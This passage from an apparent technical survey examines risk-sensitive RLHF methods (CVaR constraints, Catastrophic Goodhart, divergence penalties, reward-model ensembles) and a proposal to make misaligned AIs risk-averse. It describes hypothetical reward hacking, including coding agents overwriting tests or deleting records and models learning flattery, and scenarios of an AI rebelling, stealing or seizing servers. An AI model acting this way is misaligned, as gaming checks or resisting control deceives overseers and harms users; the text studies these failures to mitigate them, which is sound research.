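∫₀¹ w(u) · (Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u))₊ du ≥ κ

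where Q(u) is the cost a fraction u of the way along a line, w(u) is a weighting curve like those of the spectral measures, and κ is the improvement required. The CVaR version puts all the weight on the costliest tenth.

The small plus sign means that the constraint adds up improvements and counts any deterioration as zero. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the trained model's responses have a cost of −11 in 99.9 per cent of cases and 100,000 in the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.999 × 11 = 10.99, which meets the requirement of κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. The CVaR version gives 10 × 0.099 × 11 = 10.89, so the model passes that too. Yet the average cost over the worst tenth of responses has risen from 0 to about 989. The mean cost has risen from 0 to 89, so the model would have failed Safe RLHF's limit on the mean.

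The theorem behind RAD guarantees that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ minus the total deterioration across quantiles. The full improvement of κ is certain only if no quantile gets worse, which the constraint doesn't enforce. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training. That may be true of the costs they could sample, but a sample contains few of the worst 0.1 per cent of responses, so it gives little evidence about whether those got worse.

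To train on this constraint, Chittepu and colleagues sample two responses to each prompt, pool the costs to estimate the quantiles, and smooth the comparison with a technique from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. A weight that changes during training then combines the result with the reward, as in Safe RLHF. Each response earns credit for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. Two responses whose costs exceed the same quantiles therefore get the same credit, even if one has a cost of 50 and the other 50,000. The exact formula would divide by the density of responses around each quantile, which would give scattered extremes more influence. The researchers don't know that density, so they leave it out.

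They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. The table shows how often the cost model classed responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful response. All figures are averages over three training runs.

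| Model | Judged safe, BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe responses from 7 to 3 per cent. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from weighting the worst outcomes more heavily rather than from comparing distributions. The comparison is imperfect because the RAD models and the Safe RLHF models used different policy-gradient algorithms.

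The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF. On the arbitrary scale Chittepu and colleagues use, Safe RLHF lowered the starting model's mean cost by 138.5, and the CVaR version lowered it by 12.5 less, giving up about 9 per cent of the reduction. Its reward-model scores for helpfulness were also lower. But it beat Safe RLHF by 56.6 on the weighted measure, which covers only the worst tenth of responses. A designer worried about severe harm might accept the higher mean cost and lower helpfulness, but which method is safer depends on whether one compares the mean or the tail. The exponential version, which gives some weight to every response and more to costlier ones, was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and had no clear disadvantage in mean cost.

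The tail in these experiments is the worst tenth of responses, so a disaster that happened once in a thousand responses would make up only a hundredth of it. The cost model used in training also scored the responses to the BeaverTails prompts, so the test couldn't reveal that model's mistakes.

HarmBench is a better check, because Chittepu and colleagues didn't use it to train or select any of the models, and the judge was independent. There, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF shrinks to 3.7 percentage points, with standard deviations across the three runs of 7.8 points for its wins and 6.6 for its losses. The exponential version has a clearer lead of about 8 points. But the judgments only show which response was less harmful, not by how much.

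## Risk aversion applied to a wrong reward

Risk measures and constraints work on a score. If the score leaves out some harm, greater caution about low scores may do nothing to prevent it and can even encourage it. The same caution does protect against a different fault, in which a rare response earns a far higher reward than it should.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose two coding agents each pass all the tests on 90 per cent of their jobs, for a score of 1, and score 0 on the rest. One of them also deletes customer records in one job in a hundred, but the tests don't check for this. The two agents' scores have the same distribution, so every risk measure has the same value for both. CVaR, for example, is 0.8 for both at α = 0.5, 0.5 at α = 0.2, and 0 at α = 0.05.

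The general argument is:

1. The risk measures in this literature depend only on the distribution of proxy returns.
2. Two policies can have the same distribution of proxy returns although one does far more harm.
3. Every such measure then gives both policies the same value, whatever the risk level.
4. Training that maximises the measure therefore has no reason to choose the less harmful policy.

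So no choice of α can reveal a harm that the proxy doesn't score.

Risk measures such as CVaR are, by definition, calculated from proxy returns alone. CVaR at 5 per cent, for example, puts all its weight on failed jobs. If deletions are equally common in passed and failed jobs, nine in ten deletions occur in passed jobs and are left out of the calculation. Nested measures also depend on when rewards arrive, but two agents whose proxy rewards match at every step still get the same score.

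Training can break the tie, because it usually includes more than a risk measure. If the reference model hardly ever deletes records, a KL penalty favours the agent that doesn't delete them. A separate cost model or a shield could also help. But these add information that the score lacks, and they would do so just as well with the plain mean.

### Do harmful responses get low scores?

A defender of risk measures can reply that exact ties are unusual. Reward models learn from people who mostly dislike harmful answers, so harmful answers tend to get low scores, and training on the lower tail should reduce them. The experiments with toxicity classifiers and cost models support this, and some of the gains remained when a separate model judged the answers.

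The reply is right about harms that the score detects. However, it depends on most harmful responses getting low scores, and people sometimes support it with evidence for a different claim, that most low-scoring responses are harmful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and the reward model gives 95 of them very low scores and the other five ordinary ones. Training that eliminated the low-scoring responses would prevent 95 per cent of the harmful ones, which is well worth having. Lowering α further would not prevent the other five, which could be the worst of the hundred.

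A correlation between proxy and true reward also depends on which agent's behaviour we sample. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were still strongly correlated across the trained agent's episodes.

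In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Its designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left their own passengers stuck. *Correlated Proxies* reports that high speed and short commutes are correlated when a standard model of human driving controls the cars, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when their learning agents drove.

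A proxy can correlate strongly with the true goal overall but not among the options that score best on it, which are the ones training selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the true goal plus an independent error. When the error is prone to extreme values, they suggest as a rough guide that selection can become counterproductive beyond the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation. This is about the top half for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

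### Exploits that work every time

The car on the ramp can stop in every episode, whether traffic is light or heavy, so its strategy doesn't depend on luck. A risk measure applied to average speed would probably have encouraged it to stop, though Pan and colleagues didn't test one.

Honest work often has more variable scores than cheating, because some tasks are hard. Suppose an honest coding agent scores 12 on the nine jobs in ten that it solves and 2 on the others. Another agent overwrites any test it can't pass and always scores 10, after a deduction for untidy code. The honest agent has the higher mean, 11 against 10. But the cheat scores 10 against 2 on CVaR at 5 per cent, VaR at 5 per cent and the worst case. It also scores higher under the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.11.

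Here risk aversion turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The chatbots that learned to please gameable users had the same advantage, because those users' approval was easy to get and raised the lowest ratings. A designer who switches to CVaR because honest failures look dangerous should therefore check whether cheating is the easiest way to avoid a low score.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Other exploits earn enormous rewards, but the reference model hardly ever produces them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail to prevent such exploits. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

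They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In their first theorem, they prove that if the reference model's proxy returns are heavy-tailed, then for any target M, however high, and any KL limit ε, however small, some distribution of returns has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the reference distribution below ε.

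The proof constructs such a distribution. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These responses score more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. If c = 10 and the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The contribution to the mean is at least 10 in both cases. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at both thresholds.

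A second theorem shows that if the true utility is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. A third theorem shows that a language-model policy can implement the construction, because each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. Together, the three theorems imply that the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence and the gain in true utility both approach zero. None of them requires the error to be independent of the true utility.

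The outlook is much better if the error and the utility are independent, both are light-tailed and the utility has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the average true utility without limit. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

If V and X are independent, the first factor favours useful responses regardless of the second. This explanation assumes that the tails are thin enough for the averages to exist.

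Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they replace KL regularization with a rule that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds some cutoff. As the cutoff rises, average true utility returns to its starting value if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, average true utility grows without limit.

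### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

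Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so a much better exploit may exist.

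The theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence will both grow, perhaps along with true utility. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. Once the model reaches that target, the easiest way to raise the average proxy reward may be to make its rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary responses get worse.

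Later work produced heavier tails by attacking a reward model directly. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, even if the text made no sense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a pronounced upper tail. As training continued, the reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack fed token IDs from one model straight into another with a different vocabulary, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker can do than of what happens in ordinary training.

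### A jackpot worth a thousand points

A hypothetical example, not taken from these papers, shows the effect of lower-tail caution. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit once in a million responses. The exploit scores 1,000 but has no true value, and every other response scores 0.

| How often the policy uses the exploit | Mean | CVaR at 5 per cent | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
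| 1 per cent | 10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 95 per cent | 950 | 0 | 12.9 |
| 96 per cent | 960 | 200 | 13.1 |
| Always | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

Using the exploit 1 per cent of the time adds 10 points to the mean and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. It adds nothing to CVaR, because the worst 5 per cent of responses still score 0. CVaR rises only when the policy uses the exploit more than 95 per cent of the time, which requires a KL divergence of about 12.9 nats.

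With a penalty of β = 100 points per nat, the best policy for the mean uses the exploit in about 2.2 per cent of responses, while the best policy for CVaR leaves it at one in a million. With β = 50, the best policy for either objective uses the exploit nearly always, because even for CVaR the net gain is 1,000 − 50 × 13.8, or about 309 points.

A model trained on CVaR from the start would probably never find that second optimum, because CVaR doesn't improve until the model uses the exploit in more than 95 per cent of responses. The gradual schedules in CeSoR and RA-RLHF would remove this protection. They begin with α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, and at β = 50 the mean is highest when the model uses the exploit in 99.8 per cent of responses. If early training sampled the exploit and got close to that level, lowering α afterwards would keep the model there.

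CVaR offers no such protection against an exploit that the reference model already uses often. Suppose 30 per cent of its responses contain flattery, which adds 3 points to the reward but has no true value. A model that flatters every user has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the reference model. The change raises the mean reward by 2.1 points and CVaR at 5 per cent by 3, so the incentive to flatter is stronger under CVaR. Optimising CVaR can therefore block exploits that rarely earn a large reward, while leaving reliable exploits in place or making them more attractive.

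### Errors that go with bad responses

Light tails don't guarantee a good result when the size of the error depends on the quality of the response. Earlier experiments found that true performance falls when models optimise small reward models too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is the cause, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

In a simple example, true utility follows a standard bell curve. The proxy score equals true utility, except that responses with utility between −1 and 1 also get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A proxy score of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose utility is 10. As the cutoff for selection rises, the average utility of the selected responses goes back to zero. This happens even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of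 utility.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse two cases of dependence in detail. If the goal G and the error jointly follow a bell curve, then among options whose proxy score exceeds a high cutoff m, the average goal is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which makes a + c positive, so harder selection keeps improving the goal. The correlation between goal and proxy among the selected options meanwhile falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. If the error varied more than the goal and was strongly negatively related to it, a + c could be negative and selection would make things worse. But the proxy would then have been negatively correlated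 with the goal from the start.

Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is near its minimum of zero. Selecting for high proxy scores then drives the average goal towards zero. It approaches zero faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because a very large error is then stronger evidence of a very bad option. If the goal has no minimum, its average can fall without limit as selection gets harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with an error that has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail for worse options.

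If errors in the reward are independent of harm, extreme optimisation can leave average utility unchanged. It can lower average utility only if the errors are connected to harm, for example when a reward model overrates confident answers on subjects where those answers are wrong.

### Mistakes in the tail count for more

Inflating the score of a response that already scores well does not affect lower-tail training, but errors in scoring the worst responses affect it more than they would affect training on the average score.

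If a reward model wrongly scores Policy B's one-in-a-thousand disaster as an ordinary success, B's mean rises by 1 point, but its CVaR at 5 per cent rises by 20, from −9 to 11. If the model instead wrongly scores one in a thousand of Policy A's harmless episodes at −989, A's mean falls by about 1 point and its CVaR by about 20. A cautious trainer might then abandon a good policy because of a few wrong scores.

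Ni and Lai study this problem with an adversary who flips up to C of the K comparison labels. They measure *regret*, the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best policy's CVaR. When the environment's behaviour is known, the main terms of their bound grow in proportion to

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ is again the smallest slope of the comparison curve. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the ordinary learning term by about 4.5 and the term for flipped labels by 20. These are upper limits, so real losses may grow more slowly.

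The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which the current reward estimate is very uncertain, since a flipped label can do the most damage there. It was tested on a small artificial problem with nine possible choices at the start, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped labels. Over 6,000 episodes, its average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored the attacks sometimes had lower regret, though its confidence ranges became unreliable as the number of flips grew. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on the number of flipped labels in advance. The main tests kept α fixed, so they don't show how quickly real losses grow as α shrinks.

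### Capping the reward

The simplest defence against extremely high rewards given in error is to limit the reward any response can receive. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophic case they describe, but they warn that clipping rewards can also hide the size of real losses.

The theorem concerns only very high scores, so a designer could cap rewards and leave penalties unchanged. With a cap of 20, using the constructed jackpot in 1 per cent of responses would add 0.2 points to the mean instead of 10, and the penalty for a disaster would still count in full. But the cap would not stop flattery from earning 3 extra points, and it would remove any incentive for real improvements above 20.

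The cap has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues warn that if designers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, rare responses with extremely high rewards can bring the result close to its maximum while barely increasing the KL divergence. The KL penalty then pushes the rest of the model's behaviour back toward the reference model's, and the training achieves nothing useful.

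### Charging more for large changes

Another option is to replace KL with a penalty that rises faster when a response becomes much more likely. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π/π_ref ] − 1

with the average taken over the new policy's responses. In the jackpot example, using the exploit 1 per cent of the time makes it 10,000 times as likely as before. The KL cost is 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

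By a standard inequality, this divergence limits the rise in average proxy reward to at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. That standard deviation is 1 in the example, so a divergence of 100 allows a gain of at most 10, which is exactly the exploit's gain.

Zhang and colleagues prove related bounds for a family called *Rényi divergences*, which approach KL at order 1. At order 2 the Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize large changes in probability even more. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 allows only a finite rise in the average proxy reward. This doesn't prove that the true reward improves.

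The paper also shows that sampling n responses from the reference model and keeping the best one has a similar limit, because this makes any response at most n times as likely. The best of 100 responses would be the one-in-a-million jackpot only about once in 10,000 times.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping each score's sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores much more extreme. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score rose and levelled off. In the attack with nonsense text, penalties of orders 2 and 4 also prevented the later decline.

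The researchers attribute the collapse to the influence of extreme scores on the gradient. Another possible cause is that raising scores to the eighth power also squeezes together those between −1 and 1, which hides ordinary differences in quality. The comparison also used the same coefficient, β = 1, for every divergence. The penalty from a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL penalty, so a larger coefficient might have helped KL as well. Both experiments used another reward model to measure true quality.

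### Staying where the proxy was informative

*Correlated Proxies* goes further and derives a limit on the true loss. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero in the situations and actions that a base policy produces. We can then split the proxy into a part that moves in proportion to the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. If σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, the leftover part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the average of the leftover part by at most that amount times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the part that tracks the true reward, so the method maximises

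J(π, proxy) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

If the result is higher than the base policy's proxy return, the new policy has a higher true return too.

This penalty cancels the gain from both earlier exploits. If all other variation in the proxy tracks the true reward perfectly, using the jackpot 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points and incurs a penalty of 10, while flattering every user gains 2.1 points and incurs a penalty of 2.1. CVaR would block only the jackpot. However, calculating the penalty requires the correct r, and the penalty also applies to useful changes that move the policy away from the base policy.

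The divergence compares *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the policies' choices of action in each situation can miss gradual drift. In the blood-sugar simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

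The table gives the true rewards (higher is better) from the experiments. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood sugar | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 | 16.4 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 | 9.2 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.2 | −73,400 | 16.8 |
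| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 | 16.9 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 | – |

The occupancy penalty helped most in the blood sugar task, where it did almost as well as training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. In the language model task, its lead over the KL penalty was within the variation between runs, and a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward.

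Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the penalty strength in these experiments was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. They also found a weakness in how the method estimates occupancy. The theorem covers only policies that stay within situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces, since the correlation gives no information about others. A separate network, the *discriminator*, has to detect when the new policy leaves that region. In the original method, the discriminator received too little training, and some policies left the region anyway.

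Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng also changed the objective to guard against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improved worst-case returns further. But in the epidemic and blood-sugar tasks, the discriminator detected no visits outside the base policy's experience for any trained policy. The researchers suggest it may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events, in which case a policy could move into unfamiliar situations without being penalised.

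## Caution about the reward, and cautious agents

Measures such as CVaR over returns guard against bad luck under a reward that the designer takes as given. Designers can also be cautious about the reward itself and look for policies that do tolerably well under every plausible version of it. Liu, Sun and Zheng did this when they trained against the worst reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Or designers can try to make the agent itself risk-averse, so that if it ends up with bad goals, it won't take big risks to achieve them.

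Applying CVaR to the coding agent's test scores concentrates training on jobs where it fails the tests. Uncertainty about the reward could stop the agent from deleting customer records, since its owner might want more than passing tests. Risk aversion could stop it from trying to seize the company's servers if it thought it might fail.

### A reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Her training world contains no lava, so she doesn't think about it, and her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight in.

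The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as a clue to what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that works well in the world she had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

Here β is how good the robot thinks Alice is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the true reward. If Alice liked grass, she would have been unlikely to choose this proxy, so the robot becomes fairly sure that she doesn't. But rewards that punish lava severely, mildly or not at all produce the same behaviour in a world without lava, so her choice leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

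Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot careful. A policy's return averaged over the possible rewards equals its return under the average reward, so a robot that maximises this average acts as if it knew the average reward was the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones.

They tested this in small grid worlds where lava appeared only after training. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and it also did well with only raw measurements and no lava indicator. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had labels only for dirt, grass and targets. Those labels aren't a simple function of the raw measurements, so the robot had more trouble finding rewards that explained the behaviour Alice wanted and judging how unsure to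 be about them. The method also steers the robot away from unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expect the robot will need to ask its designer questions.

### Three rewards and two routes

Suppose the robot can cross a patch of unfamiliar ground or go around it, and neither route involves any randomness. The robot considers three possible rewards, and the table gives each route's return under each one.

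| Possible true reward | Probability | Cross | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground is harmless | 60% | 20 | 7 |
| The ground is slightly harmful | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| The ground is ruinous | 10% | −60 | 7 |
| *Average over rewards* | | 9 | 7 |
| *CVaR at 20 per cent over rewards* | | −25 | 7 |
| *Worst case over rewards* | | −60 | 7 |

If the designer wrote down the first reward, crossing always scores 20. Its returns have no bad tail, so CVaR over returns favours crossing at every α. The average over the three rewards favours crossing too. CVaR over the rewards favours going around, because the worst fifth of the probability consists of the ruinous reward and part of the slightly harmful one:

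(0.1 × (−60) + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −25

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR in this way. Their robot learns from human demonstrations instead of a written reward, and works out how probable each reward is, given what the demonstrator did. It then maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return

where both the average and the CVaR are taken over the possible rewards. They state the risk level the other way round, so their 0.95 is α = 0.05 here. In the example, the robot goes around unless λ is above about 0.94. Some weight on the average is useful because a purely cautious car might never merge onto a busy highway. When the environment is small and fully known, a standard linear program finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derives a policy gradient for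 the same objective, for problems with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

A defender of expected utility can object that crossing is the better choice if the 10 per cent and the −60 are both right. The best reply is that the designer may not trust the probabilities. CVaR at 20 per cent protects against underestimating any reward's probability by a factor of up to five, but not against leaving a reward out. Without the third row, crossing returns at least 10 and is better on every measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method needs initial beliefs that give some weight to a reward close to the true one.

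The cautious robot's choice also depends on where each reward's zero point is set. If we add 100 to both returns in the third row, that reward still favours going around by 67 points. But crossing now returns 20, 10 or 40, so its worst case is 10. The worst case for going around is 7, so the cautious robot crosses. Each reward therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by measuring returns relative to typical behaviour in the training world. Brown and colleagues offer a version that measures how far the robot falls short of the demonstrator.

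### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can list all the rewards that might describe a good chatbot answer. Researchers have instead trained several reward models on the same comparisons and treated their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five at a time, identical except for the random starting values of their output layers and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

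- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores

A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It labelled the comparisons used for training and scored the final answers. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to simulate disagreement among people.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With a single reward model, true quality rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. Both pessimistic rules prevented the fall, but the plain mean did not when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final scores were higher than those of single reward models by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and 75 per cent when they were noisy.

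In reinforcement learning with PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses fewer computing resources by replacing three separate networks with one that has three output layers. True quality declined less than with a single reward model. But the three outputs depend on the same internal features, so they are probably more likely than separate networks to share mistakes.

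### Errors that every member shares

We can write the score from member i of an ensemble as

true value + shared error + member i's own error

Disagreement between members reveals only errors they don't share. The shared error raises every score equally, so it adds nothing to the variance and remains in the lowest score. The hypothetical scores below illustrate this with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
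|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer to a hard question | 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 | 12 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Nonsense that fools one member | 2, 2, 2, 2, 57 | 13 | 2 | −229 |
| Flattery that all five overrate | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The nonsense answer has the highest mean score. Both pessimistic rules reject it, since ensembles are good at catching such answers, but they then select the flattery over the honest answer. All five members score the flattery alike, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about it. Adding more members trained in the same way wouldn't help.

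The experiments by Coste and colleagues could hardly have revealed this problem, because the wrong labels in their data were random. Human raters often make mistakes in the same direction. If most of them like flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to score it highly.

In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in practice. They compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles worked better, presumably because their members differed more, but they didn't eliminate reward hacking. For example, models trained to be helpful learned to put far too many answers in list form, and every member of the ensemble scored those answers highly.

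In 2025 Alexander Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA used disagreement between reward models to improve the reward model. They trained a language model to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another did not, and added those responses to the training data as bad examples. This can correct mistakes that nobody knew about, but only if at least one reward model doesn't make them. Correcting an error that all the reward models make requires information from another source, such as raters with different standards or a check on what happened after people followed the advice.

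### Agents that prefer a sure payment

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose building caution into the agent's own preferences, in case it turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system might see rebellion as its only chance of achieving much. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AI systems for their work, so that they have something to lose, and training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before.

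If a misaligned AI valued every dollar equally and had an even chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. Forethought recommends training towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. The α here is the strength of the AI's aversion to risk, not the tail fraction in CVaR, and the main example uses α = 0.01. An even chance of $100 is then worth

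−100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ $38

so the AI would rather have a sure $40. The formula is the entropic risk measure with β = 0.01, applied to the AI's money instead of its training score.

This utility can never exceed 1, even for an AI that owns the universe. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability q and otherwise leave it with nothing, and that the developers would keep their promise to pay with probability p. It cooperates if the payment is more than

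(1/α) × ln( p / (p − q) )

With p at 51 per cent and q at 50 per cent, a payment of about $394 is enough. If the AI gave the developers a 90 per cent chance of paying, about $81 would be enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. But if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay, no payment is large enough.

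### A broad target that is easy to reward

Forethought argues that this kind of risk aversion is easier to train than good values, partly because a wider range of training outcomes would be good enough. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is completely misaligned by the usual standard, but developers could still buy its cooperation if it had diminishing returns to resources. The exact degree of risk aversion doesn't matter much. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, but $3.94 million would still prevent the rebellion.

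Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI may then prefer stealing when it is more likely to pay out than cooperating. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, because the expected utility is 0.09 for stealing and 0.50 for cooperating. At α = 0.1 it steals, because the expected utilities are 0.63 and 0.51.

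The other main premise is that developers can reward risk aversion accurately. It's hard to tell whether an AI that wrote a million lines of code followed its instructions, but a short calculation shows which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. With CARA, developers can do this calculation without knowing how much money the AI already has or expects to receive from unrelated sources.

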